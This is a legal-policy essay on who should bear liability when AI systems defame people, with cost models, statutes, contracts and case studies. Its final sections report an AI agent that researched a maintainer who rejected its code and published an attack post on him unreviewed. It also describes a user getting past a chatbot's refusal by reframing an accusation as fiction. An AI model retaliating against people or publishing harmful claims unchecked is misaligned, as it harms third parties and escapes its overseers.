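The absolute measure makes sense if a deployer is liable for its software as an employer is liable for its staff. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold, above which one defendant may have to pay the other defendants' shares as well.

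But the figure of 71 depends heavily on that assumption, because a participant who rescaled every share in exact proportion would usually still count as letting the deployer off. The 26 answers are better evidence that people actively move the AI system's blame onto victims and users, but even that number is uncertain. People often change their answers when they repeat a task, and the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without being told that the AI system was off the list. In the kidnapping and diet stories, the deployer had also done nothing to cause the harm, so a careful juror had good reason not to give it the AI system's share.

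Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Jurors who know about the rule might invent a little fault for a rich deployer so that the victim gets paid, but few study participants did so. After learning a rule with a threshold, participants crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only rules without thresholds. For joint and several liability, the estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

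Those who did change their division of blame rarely mentioned the money. One raised a deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold for paying the whole award, by assuming without any basis in the story that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe. The experiment rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one, because the data for the 51% rule are compatible with an increase of up to 15 points. The proposal also would not help the victims in the 23 answers that put the extra blame on them alone.

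The participants each read a paragraph at home, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to persuade one another. None of the stories was about libel, where the victim seldom shares the blame. The study also treats the developer and the deployer as a single party, on the ground that two corporations can settle their shares by contract. This is its most important limit for AI companies, because it means the study cannot show whether jurors would blame an airline or the firm that trained its model. It does suggest that some blame falls on the nearest human, the pattern Elish called a moral crumple zone, even when jurors start by blaming the machine.

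### Putting the cost on whoever can prevent the harm

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a different basis for dividing losses in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. A party that must pay for a harm will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm. The law should therefore put the loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider. If a court cannot tell who that is, it should choose the party best placed to find out and pay others to act.

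Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and 50 of them contain false accusations that do $1,000 of harm each. The daily harm is $50,000. The developer can spend $5,000 on a filter that stops 40 of the 50. The deployer can spend $2,000 comparing answers with their sources, which would stop 60% of the false accusations that reach it. Users could spend a total of $100,000 checking every answer.

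| Who acts | Accusations left | Harm | Cost of prevention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Deployer only | 20 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| Developer only | 10 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Developer and deployer | 4 | $4,000 | $7,000 | $11,000 |
| Users only, with no mistakes | 0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The deployer's check is the cheapest precaution per accusation stopped, at about $67 compared with $125 for the filter. A court that took the phrase "cheapest cost avoider" literally might put the whole duty on the deployer, which would double the lowest possible total cost. Each firm's precaution is worth its cost even if the other firm has already acted. The filter reduces the harm by a further $16,000 after the deployer's check, and the check by a further $6,000 after the filter.

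Suppose the law made the developer pay a fixed share $x$ of any remaining harm, and the deployer the rest. If the deployer already runs its check, the developer gains from adding the filter when $16{,}000x > 5{,}000$. If the developer already runs its filter, the deployer gains from adding the check when $6{,}000(1-x) > 2{,}000$. Both firms act if the developer's share is between about 31% and 67%. An equal split would work, but a firm that paid only 20% would save money by doing nothing.

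Under a negligence rule, a firm that skips a worthwhile precaution is at fault, so both firms have a reason to take worthwhile precautions even without fixed shares of liability. But if both take them, neither is negligent, and the four people a day whom the chatbot still accuses recover nothing. Strict liability would give those four people $4,000 in total without changing which precautions the firms should take.

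The example assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If the deployer's software misses most of the same accusations as the filter and stops only one of the remaining ten, it costs $2,000 and prevents only $1,000 of harm. The example also leaves out good answers that the systems wrongly block. If the filter blocked 500 of those a day, it would still be worthwhile as long as each was worth less than $22.

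Courts seldom know figures like these. The firms can measure them, but Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages them from doing so. Calabresi's fallback is useful here because it puts the loss on a party able to measure the figures, which gives a firm some reason to do it.

His theory also takes no account of who deserves the loss. A public figure could, perhaps with little effort, ask the main chatbots about himself every month and report their errors. But it would hardly be fair to make him bear the loss for not doing so, when he may never have used them.

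### The answers a user means to publish

Checking a million answers costs twice as much as the harm the answers do, so the law should not expect users to check everything. The calculation is different for the few answers that a user intends to print or post. The user knows which ones those are, while the developer and usually the deployer do not.

Suppose that on an average day users plan to publish 100 answers that accuse a named person, and that these include one of the four false accusations that got past both firms. In print, it reaches thousands of people and does $50,000 of harm instead of $1,000. Checking each answer properly, for example by reading the court record, costs $20, or $2,000 a day for all 100. The checks would be worth the money even if a false accusation appeared only once every three weeks.

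A user who publishes without checking should therefore bear a substantial share of the fault, and a newspaper should bear more than a private person because it has staff who know how to check. This does not excuse the firms, because the harm their precautions prevent in unpublished answers is enough to justify the expense. The deployer can also shorten the user's check, perhaps from an hour to two minutes, by showing the passage the answer relied on. A company that sells its chatbot to newsrooms knows that customers will publish the output, so a court could reasonably expect it to do more checking than the provider of a general assistant.

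### What lawmakers have decided so far

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reports that some developers had tried this defence and describes the ban as narrow. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, pointed to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm.

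Air Canada could not argue in a California court today that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. But a defendant may still offer evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. For example, a developer can blame the deployer's instructions, and a deployer can blame the user's prompt. Much like phase 2 of the mock-jury experiment, the California section removes the AI system from the parties that can be blamed without deciding who takes on its share.

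A proposal in Congress would go further and specify who is liable. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the companies that build the most advanced models, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

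The liability clause would put the AI system's share on the developer, whereas the absolute measure in the experiment put it on the deployer. The clause fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a chatbot that libels a stranger, because a court would have to decide whether a false sentence is an "action". MacIsaac would count as a third party, but a user who followed bad medical advice probably would not. It is also unclear whether a deployer that switched off the model's safeguards would share the cost. The sponsors are still asking for comments before they write the bill.

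Colorado has passed the most detailed rule on dividing fault between developers and deployers. *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a broader AI law weeks before that law was due to take effect, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes. From January 1, 2027, it will govern software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. If such a decision leads to a claim under the state's discrimination laws, the court must assign the developer and deployer their shares of the fault. The law creates no new joint and several liability, so if one firm is bankrupt, a rejected job applicant may be unable to collect its share from the other.

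A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer had intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. If an employer ranks job applicants with a program sold for planning shifts, only the employer is liable, provided that the developer supplied the required documentation. That documentation covers the software's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to build it. The rule matches liability to control fairly well, because the employer chose the new use and the developer could not prevent it.

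The definitions are easier to exploit. The maker of a component does not count as a developer if someone else builds the component into a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model therefore has a reason not to ask what its customers are building. The law also does not cover a general chatbot if nobody intends or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

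The EU's AI Act assigns duties to each firm in the supply chain and leaves compensation to other laws. Developers of general-purpose models must give firms that build on their models documentation of what the models can and cannot do, although most open-source developers are exempt. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, a firm that puts its own name on a system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must still supply information and technical help, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents.

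*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Once the duties apply, a breach will help a victim show which firm failed, and under the 2024 Directive a breach of mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume a defect. The Directive does not cover libel, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in other claims over AI, so a German or French libel victim must rely on national law.

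### What contracts do to the division

Book publishers have long used contracts to shift the cost of libel to authors. The author typically promises that the book defames nobody and agrees to cover the publisher's losses if it does. An English statute of 1952 allows such an indemnity unless the person it protects knew that the text was defamatory and did not reasonably believe there was a defence. The arrangement makes some sense because the author usually knows better than the publisher whether the facts are right.

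In contracts for AI models, the party that knows less about the model often promises to cover the losses. Under OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, users had to check answers for accuracy before relying on or sharing them. Business customers had to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims over their use of the service, and OpenAI limited its own liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was more. An airline that signs such terms agrees to pay for errors that it could not have detected during the model's training and may have little power to fix.

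Developers sometimes accept the cost themselves. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI began promising to defend paying customers against copyright claims over their systems' output, because fear of such claims was putting off buyers. They could offer the same for libel if enough customers asked for it. A large airline may be able to negotiate that, but a start-up that accepts the standard terms cannot. Nguyen and colleagues assume that developers and deployers will settle their shares of liability by contract, which is realistic only for fairly large customers.

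In the example of the 50 accusations, an indemnity reduces the developer's share of the harm to nothing. The developer then has no direct reason to run the filter, and the daily total rises from $11,000 to $22,000. A single large deployer could solve this by paying the developer to run the filter, since it costs $5,000 and saves $16,000. With a thousand small deployers, each would prefer that the others paid.

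Terms of service can also keep victims who are customers out of court. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its software confused him with another man, and in October 2024 a federal court put his case on hold for arbitration, a private procedure that many consumer contracts require. Someone who has never had an account with the company has not agreed to arbitration and can go to court. A deployer's promise to indemnify the developer is worthless if the deployer cannot pay, and insurance may not cover the loss. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

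Some lawmakers and campaigners want to make these terms unenforceable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns about risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model product liability bill under which developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable. The bill would void business contracts that pass a leading developer's liability on to others. The institute's separate model bill on strict liability would also bar compulsory arbitration and waivers of liability.

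A complete ban on indemnities would go too far. If an airline insists that the developer switch off a filter that slows its chatbot down, the developer should be free to demand that the airline pay for any resulting harm, and the airline should be free to agree. Colorado's law comes closer to the right rule. It voids a contract term that protects a developer or deployer from paying for its own part in unlawful discrimination, but makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the software in an unintended way. The firms may still buy insurance. Because the ban covers only discrimination, the airline whose chatbot accused a man of fraud would still owe the developer its $30,000.

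## Four AI cases put to the old rules

The old press rules applied to printers, publishers and booksellers. An AI company is none of these, so a court that borrows one of the rules must first decide which of their jobs the company is doing.

### Press maker, author, publisher or supplier

A developer that releases a model's weights is arguably like a press maker, because it supplies a general tool without knowing who will use it or for what, and it cannot take the tool back. In 1637, a carpenter who built a press had to report his customer but was not liable for the customer's books. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) places ChatGPT among inventions, such as the printing press and the elevator, that alarmed people and led to hasty laws. Dickinson argues that the ordinary rules on contracts, fraud and injury can deal with it. The comparison with a press is weaker when a model produces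 an accusation that nobody had thought of, because a press prints only what somebody has set in type.

When nobody else composed the sentence, the developer looks more like its author, which is roughly how the Munich court saw Google. According to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the *Bouck* ruling on Meta's advertising software may make it easier to sue platforms as creators of unlawful content, although other courts need not follow it. In a review of an article by Volokh, published on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss one another's work, John Goldberg agreed that companies offering language models are much more exposed to libel claims than traditional platforms.

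But nobody at Google decided to accuse MacIsaac, as an author would have. Justice Amy Coney Barrett drew a similar distinction in a 2024 social media case that Newman discusses. If people decide to remove posts that promote a candidate and write a program to find them, the program carries out their choice. Barrett was less sure that anyone has made a choice about a particular post if they ask an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful". She was writing about free speech, but a developer differs from an author in the same way.

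A company that runs its own chatbot resembles a publisher, who need not write any of the books they publish. Both decide to issue the text, earn money from it and can withdraw it. But a publisher can send a manuscript to a lawyer before printing, whereas a chatbot company has in effect agreed to publish everything that an unreliable writer will ever produce. This makes checking harder, but a print publisher who signed such a contract would get little sympathy for that difficulty.

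When a shop licenses a model and puts its own name on the assistant, the developer resembles a supplier of parts, such as the founder who cast a printer's type, and the EU's new product rules treat it as one. But type carried no message, and the founder could not alter it once the printer had bought it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers generates every answer and can change the model at any time.

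A news agency is a closer match for a developer that licenses its model, since newspapers print the agency's text under their own names. In 1933 the Florida Supreme Court excused a newspaper that had reprinted an agency's story with no reason to doubt it, and other American courts later accepted the same defence. The victim could still sue the agency. Deployers would welcome such a rule, but it depended on the agency's reputation for accuracy, and a deployer that has seen its supplier's error rates has less excuse for trusting every answer. An agency also sends the same story to all its subscribers, so it can send them all the same correction.

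In this comparison, the deployer is usually like the newspaper, but it is closer to an author when its own files supply the facts. A user who asks an honest question is like a reader, while one who dictates an accusation is like a customer who brings a handbill to a printer.

One company can therefore be a press maker when it gives away model weights, a news agency when it licenses a model and a publisher when it runs a chatbot. A statute that gave all developers a single role would misdescribe much of what they do.

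### A crime that nobody had reported

A Utah man named Murray alleges that Google's AI Overviews accused him of sex crimes, in words that appeared nowhere else. In his complaint, quoted in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, he says that strangers questioned him in shops and petrol stations and that he lost clients. He also says that his house cleaners stopped coming when their mother heard the story, and that she called him a "sex offender" and admitted spreading the label around town. No court has tested these claims.

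If Murray's allegations are true, most of the questions have easy answers. Murray can find Google. No source contained the words, so they are Google's, and Google could have caught them by comparing the summary with its sources. Nobody at Google knew about them before he complained. Google could also have prevented the harm most easily, since a searcher would have had to look up court records to discover the mistake.

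The cleaners' mother repeated a libel, and she could have prevented that part of the damage by asking Murray about it first. Google may still owe the same damages, because English courts make the original publisher pay for repetition it should have foreseen, and people can be expected to gossip about a supposed sex offender.

Knowledge becomes the main issue once a victim complains. James Keene, an author whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, sued Google over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says in his amended complaint of October 14, 2026 that he complained twice in May 2025 and again after June 27. Google apologised privately and called the statements an unknown error by its AI platform. He alleges that on June 15, 2026, more than a year after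 he first complained, an Overview again said he was serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina.

Keene also objects to newer statements, including that he was a "drug/gun dealer" (July) and had received a sentence for a weapons conspiracy (September). He says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. His 2025 complaints are good evidence that Google knew about the life sentence claim, but much weaker evidence that it knew about the gun claims, which a filter for the original accusation would have missed. This matters because the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, someone who is public only in connection with a particular subject, so he must prove actual malice. In September the judge let part of the case continue and left open whether readers had seen a disclaimer.

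### A mistake in the shop's own files

Suppose a hardware shop keeps notes on local tradesmen for its staff. One employee has written that a plumber called Ward stole from a customer, having confused him with somebody else. The shop then adds an AI assistant, built on another firm's model, to its website and lets it search the notes. A customer asks for a good plumber, and the assistant advises her to avoid Ward, calling him a thief.

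Ward can easily find the shop but may never learn who made the model. The accusation came from the shop, since the model added nothing to the note. The employee should have known better, while the manager may never have read the note and the developer had no way of knowing the truth. The developer could reduce the risk only by making its model treat the documents it is given as unreliable, which would make the model useless to most shops.

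The shop could have prevented the harm by checking every note or by blocking the assistant's access to the folder, which would have taken a few minutes. Libel law often protects staff who honestly warn one another about a suspected thief, so the note might never have cost the shop anything if it had stayed in the back office. Connecting the folder to the website put the accusation in front of customers.

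The balance of blame changes if the note records only that a customer suspected Ward and the assistant reports a conviction. The shop would still be responsible for the folder, but the claim that Ward was convicted would come from the model, and Ward would have a reason to ask how the developer had tuned and tested it.

### A story the user wanted

A tenant quarrelling with his landlady asks a chatbot for a news report saying she burned down a building for the insurance money. The chatbot refuses. He asks for a scene from a novel instead, gives the arsonist the landlady's name, deletes the title and posts the result on the town's online forum under a false name.

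The user made the accusation, although he typed hardly any of the published words. He alone knew that it was false, and he could have prevented the harm simply by not posting it. The chatbot company sent the story only to him, so the landlady's reputation was unharmed until he posted it. The company could have refused to write the scene, but unless a landlady is well known, nothing distinguishes her name from an invented one. A filter strict enough to protect her would block a lot of crime fiction.

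The tenant may be hard to find, and what he did may be hard to prove. If the forum identifies him, he will probably say that he asked an honest question and believed the answer, which would make the company look as responsible as Google does in Murray's complaint. The post alone cannot show whether he is telling the truth, because a crime the AI invented unprompted reads the same as one he asked it to invent. In *Starbuck*, Judge Adams would not accept Google's claim about manipulative prompts without evidence. A record of the tenant's prompts would provide that evidence here, so the company has its own reason to keep one.

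A user can also publish a falsehood through carelessness. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica ran quotations attributed to the engineer Scott Shambaugh that its senior AI reporter had generated with AI. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the site admitted this and that the reporter apologised and took responsibility. He thought the episode showed the system working, because readers knew whom to blame. In *Defamation by AI*, a lawyer's article for the Dallas bar, Fuller (2026) expects that even if AI companies keep winning their cases, there could be an explosion of claims against people who republish what the systems invent.

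### An attack that nobody read first

The faulty Ars Technica article was about another false text, a blog post that an AI agent wrote about Shambaugh. He helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* reports that in February 2026 he declined a change the agent had submitted, under a policy that required a human contributor. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published the post, which attacked him in about 1,100 words. Shambaugh calls it defamatory and says it contained factual errors. A court might regard some of it as opinion, which libel law usually protects.

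About a week later, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. In the statement The Shamblog reprints, the operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to blog often, and usually answered its questions with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

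The agent worked from a short personality file in plain English, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be "an asshole". The operator and the agent could both edit the file, and the operator no longer knew who had written some lines. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

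Nobody could identify the operator at first, and a court would still need to know who it was. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The operator learned of the post no later than when the agent reported the complaints, and could have prevented it more easily than anyone else. Reading the 1,100-word post would have taken about five minutes, and telling the agent to save drafts without publishing them would have taken one sentence.

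The operator resembles the absentee newspaper owners of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The majority in *Holbrook* would not convict such owners merely for giving an editor full discretion, but a court could punish the editor instead. An agent cannot be prosecuted, so excusing its operator on that ground would leave nobody responsible. A comment from the agent's own account defended the operator on the ground that a boss can retrain or sack an employee but can do little to an agent. This is wrong, since an operator can switch an agent off at any time.

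Suppose the agent had run on an open-weight model that a stranger had stripped of its safeguards and posted online. Nothing the operator has said suggests this, but people share such models freely. The stranger would be another defendant, probably as hard to find as the operator, and no provider could suspend the account. Hilbert would move responsibility away from a developer whose safeguards somebody else has removed, and towards the people who deploy and use the altered model.

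The developer can reasonably blame the stranger who altered the model only if the alteration made a difference. MJ Rathbun seems to have produced its attack without tampering, so an unaltered model might have written the same post. A court could ask an expert to run the original and altered models with the operator's personality file. If they behaved alike, the developer could not blame the stranger, but it would still have a strong argument that the operator chose to publish without reviewing the post.

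Hilbert also mentions the strict liability of people who keep wild animals, which would put the whole loss on the operator. The older common law treated dogs more leniently, and an owner was strictly liable only if he knew that the dog was dangerous. An agent that had quietly fixed bugs for weeks seems comparable to a dog not known to be dangerous. After its first attack, the operator could no longer plead ignorance of the danger, and this operator kept the agent running.

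### Whom each rule would hold liable

The table applies each rule in a simple form. Under the printer-first rule, the party that is easiest to find is liable unless it names the author, as printers were under the Commons' order of 1642. The cascade follows the Belgian order of author, publisher, printer and distributor.

| Rule | Murray's invented crime | The shop's note on Ward | The tenant's story | The agent's post, on an altered model |
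|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer-first | Google | The shop | The forum or the chatbot company, unless one of them names the tenant | The site hosting the blog, or the model's original developer, unless one of them names the operator |
| Strict publisher liability | Google | The shop | The tenant | The operator |
| Seller's defence | Google, unless a court treats it as a mere seller | The shop, with the developer excused | The tenant, with the forum excused while it has no reason to know | The operator, unless they had no reason to expect an attack |
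| Liability after notice | Google, for answers given after he complains | The shop, for answers given after he complains | The tenant, and outside the US a forum that ignores a complaint | The operator once they know of the post, and outside the US a host that ignores a complaint |
| Cascade | Google, as publisher | The employee who wrote the note | The tenant alone, or the forum if he is out of reach | The operator alone, or the host if the operator is out of reach |
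| Shared fault | Google, if it was careless, with a share for the neighbour | Mostly the shop | Almost entirely the tenant | Mostly the operator, with a share for whoever removed the safeguards if that contributed |

The rules identify the same wrongdoer more often than the disputes over AI liability might suggest. They differ mainly in how they treat losses before a complaint and cases where the person at fault is out of reach.

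For Murray, the date of the complaint matters most. Suppose the accusation costs him $4,000 a month, he needs five months to trace the rumour to a search page, and the company needs another month to stop it. Strict liability gives him $24,000. Notice liability gives him at most $4,000, and nothing if a court considers a month prompt. A fault rule gives him the full $24,000 if he can point to a reasonable check that the company left out, and otherwise nothing. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh expects American law to treat facts like those in Munich much as the German judges did, except that a temporary injunction would be harder to get.

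The odd result in the shop's column is that the blame falls on the employee. Read literally, the Belgian order frees the shop because the employee is a known author living in the country. But the Congress of 1830 had in mind writers who wanted the public to read them, and the employee wrote a note for colleagues and had no say in what the website showed. The French order avoids this result because it begins with whoever decided to publish. A Belgian court could also avoid it by counting someone as the author only if they meant the words for the public.

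Every rule except printer-first makes the tenant liable straight away, but if he has vanished, only the two with a fallback give the landlady somebody to sue. Making the forum pay regardless of what it knew would be hard on a site whose operators had never seen the post. The English procedure, under which a post stays up only if its author will defend it, would at least remove the story.

The rules differ most over the agent, partly because they depend on different facts. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instructions to attack him, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. Under strict liability, whoever ran the blog is liable in all three cases, so a court would not have to choose between them. It would have to choose under the seller's defence, which would help an operator who knew nothing but not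 one who gave the order. The evidence for the first account is fairly good, since the agent's public activity ran day and night for 59 hours and the attack appeared eight hours in, but the operator holds the private instructions.

A rule requiring hosts to delete material automatically on notice would have destroyed Shambaugh's evidence. He asked GitHub, the code-sharing site where the agent had its account, to keep the account online as a public record of what had happened.

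Dickinson's confidence in general law is well founded here on fault, since a court needs no AI statute to find it careless to let a machine publish accusations that no one has read. General law helps less in identifying the defendant. Shambaugh wants new rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and would require platforms to enforce this.

### How people would respond to each rule

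If whichever party was easiest to find had to pay, some developers would stop releasing model weights, and others would release them under false names, as printers of banned books used false imprints. Chatbot companies and forums would identify all their users, while an operator who already divides work among several providers would only take more care.

Under strict publisher liability, Google and its competitors would check accusations more carefully or refuse to answer questions about named people. The public loses something if a chatbot will not discuss a mayor's bribery trial, but seldom if it will not discuss a private person such as a plumber. Shops would stop giving their AI assistants access to staff files, as they should have done anyway. The operator of an agent would have a good reason to read its posts.

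A seller's defence rewards people for not looking unless courts enforce its conditions. If ignorance alone were enough, telling an AI "You respond, dont ask me" would protect the person who gave the instruction. To prevent this, courts would have to hold, as they did against Mudie's library, that someone who arranges not to know has been careless.

Notice liability would give companies a reason to answer complaints and users a reason to search for their own names. But in the example above, it would give the company no financial reason to spend more than $4,000 to prevent a $24,000 loss. Companies may also handle complaints badly. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Munich publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter before going to court, and Google did not correct the text.

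A cascade that began with the author would tempt companies to name their customers as authors. A chatbot could ask each user to click a button accepting authorship before copying an answer, and most people would click it without reading, as they do with terms of service. The shop could have its most junior employee approve the files. Like the sitting editor, these users and employees would take the blame in the company's place.

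Under shared fault, each party would want evidence of its own care. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises AI companies to keep detailed audit trails, to have people review output on sensitive subjects such as crime, and not to rely on disclaimers alone. These are useful habits, and shared fault gives everyone who could have helped, including the tenant and the cleaners' mother, a reason to adopt them. The drawback is the cost of a trial about who did what. If Ward lost two small jobs, he could not afford an expert on how a language model handles retrieved documents. He would do better under a rule that let him collect from the shop and left the shop to pursue its supplier.
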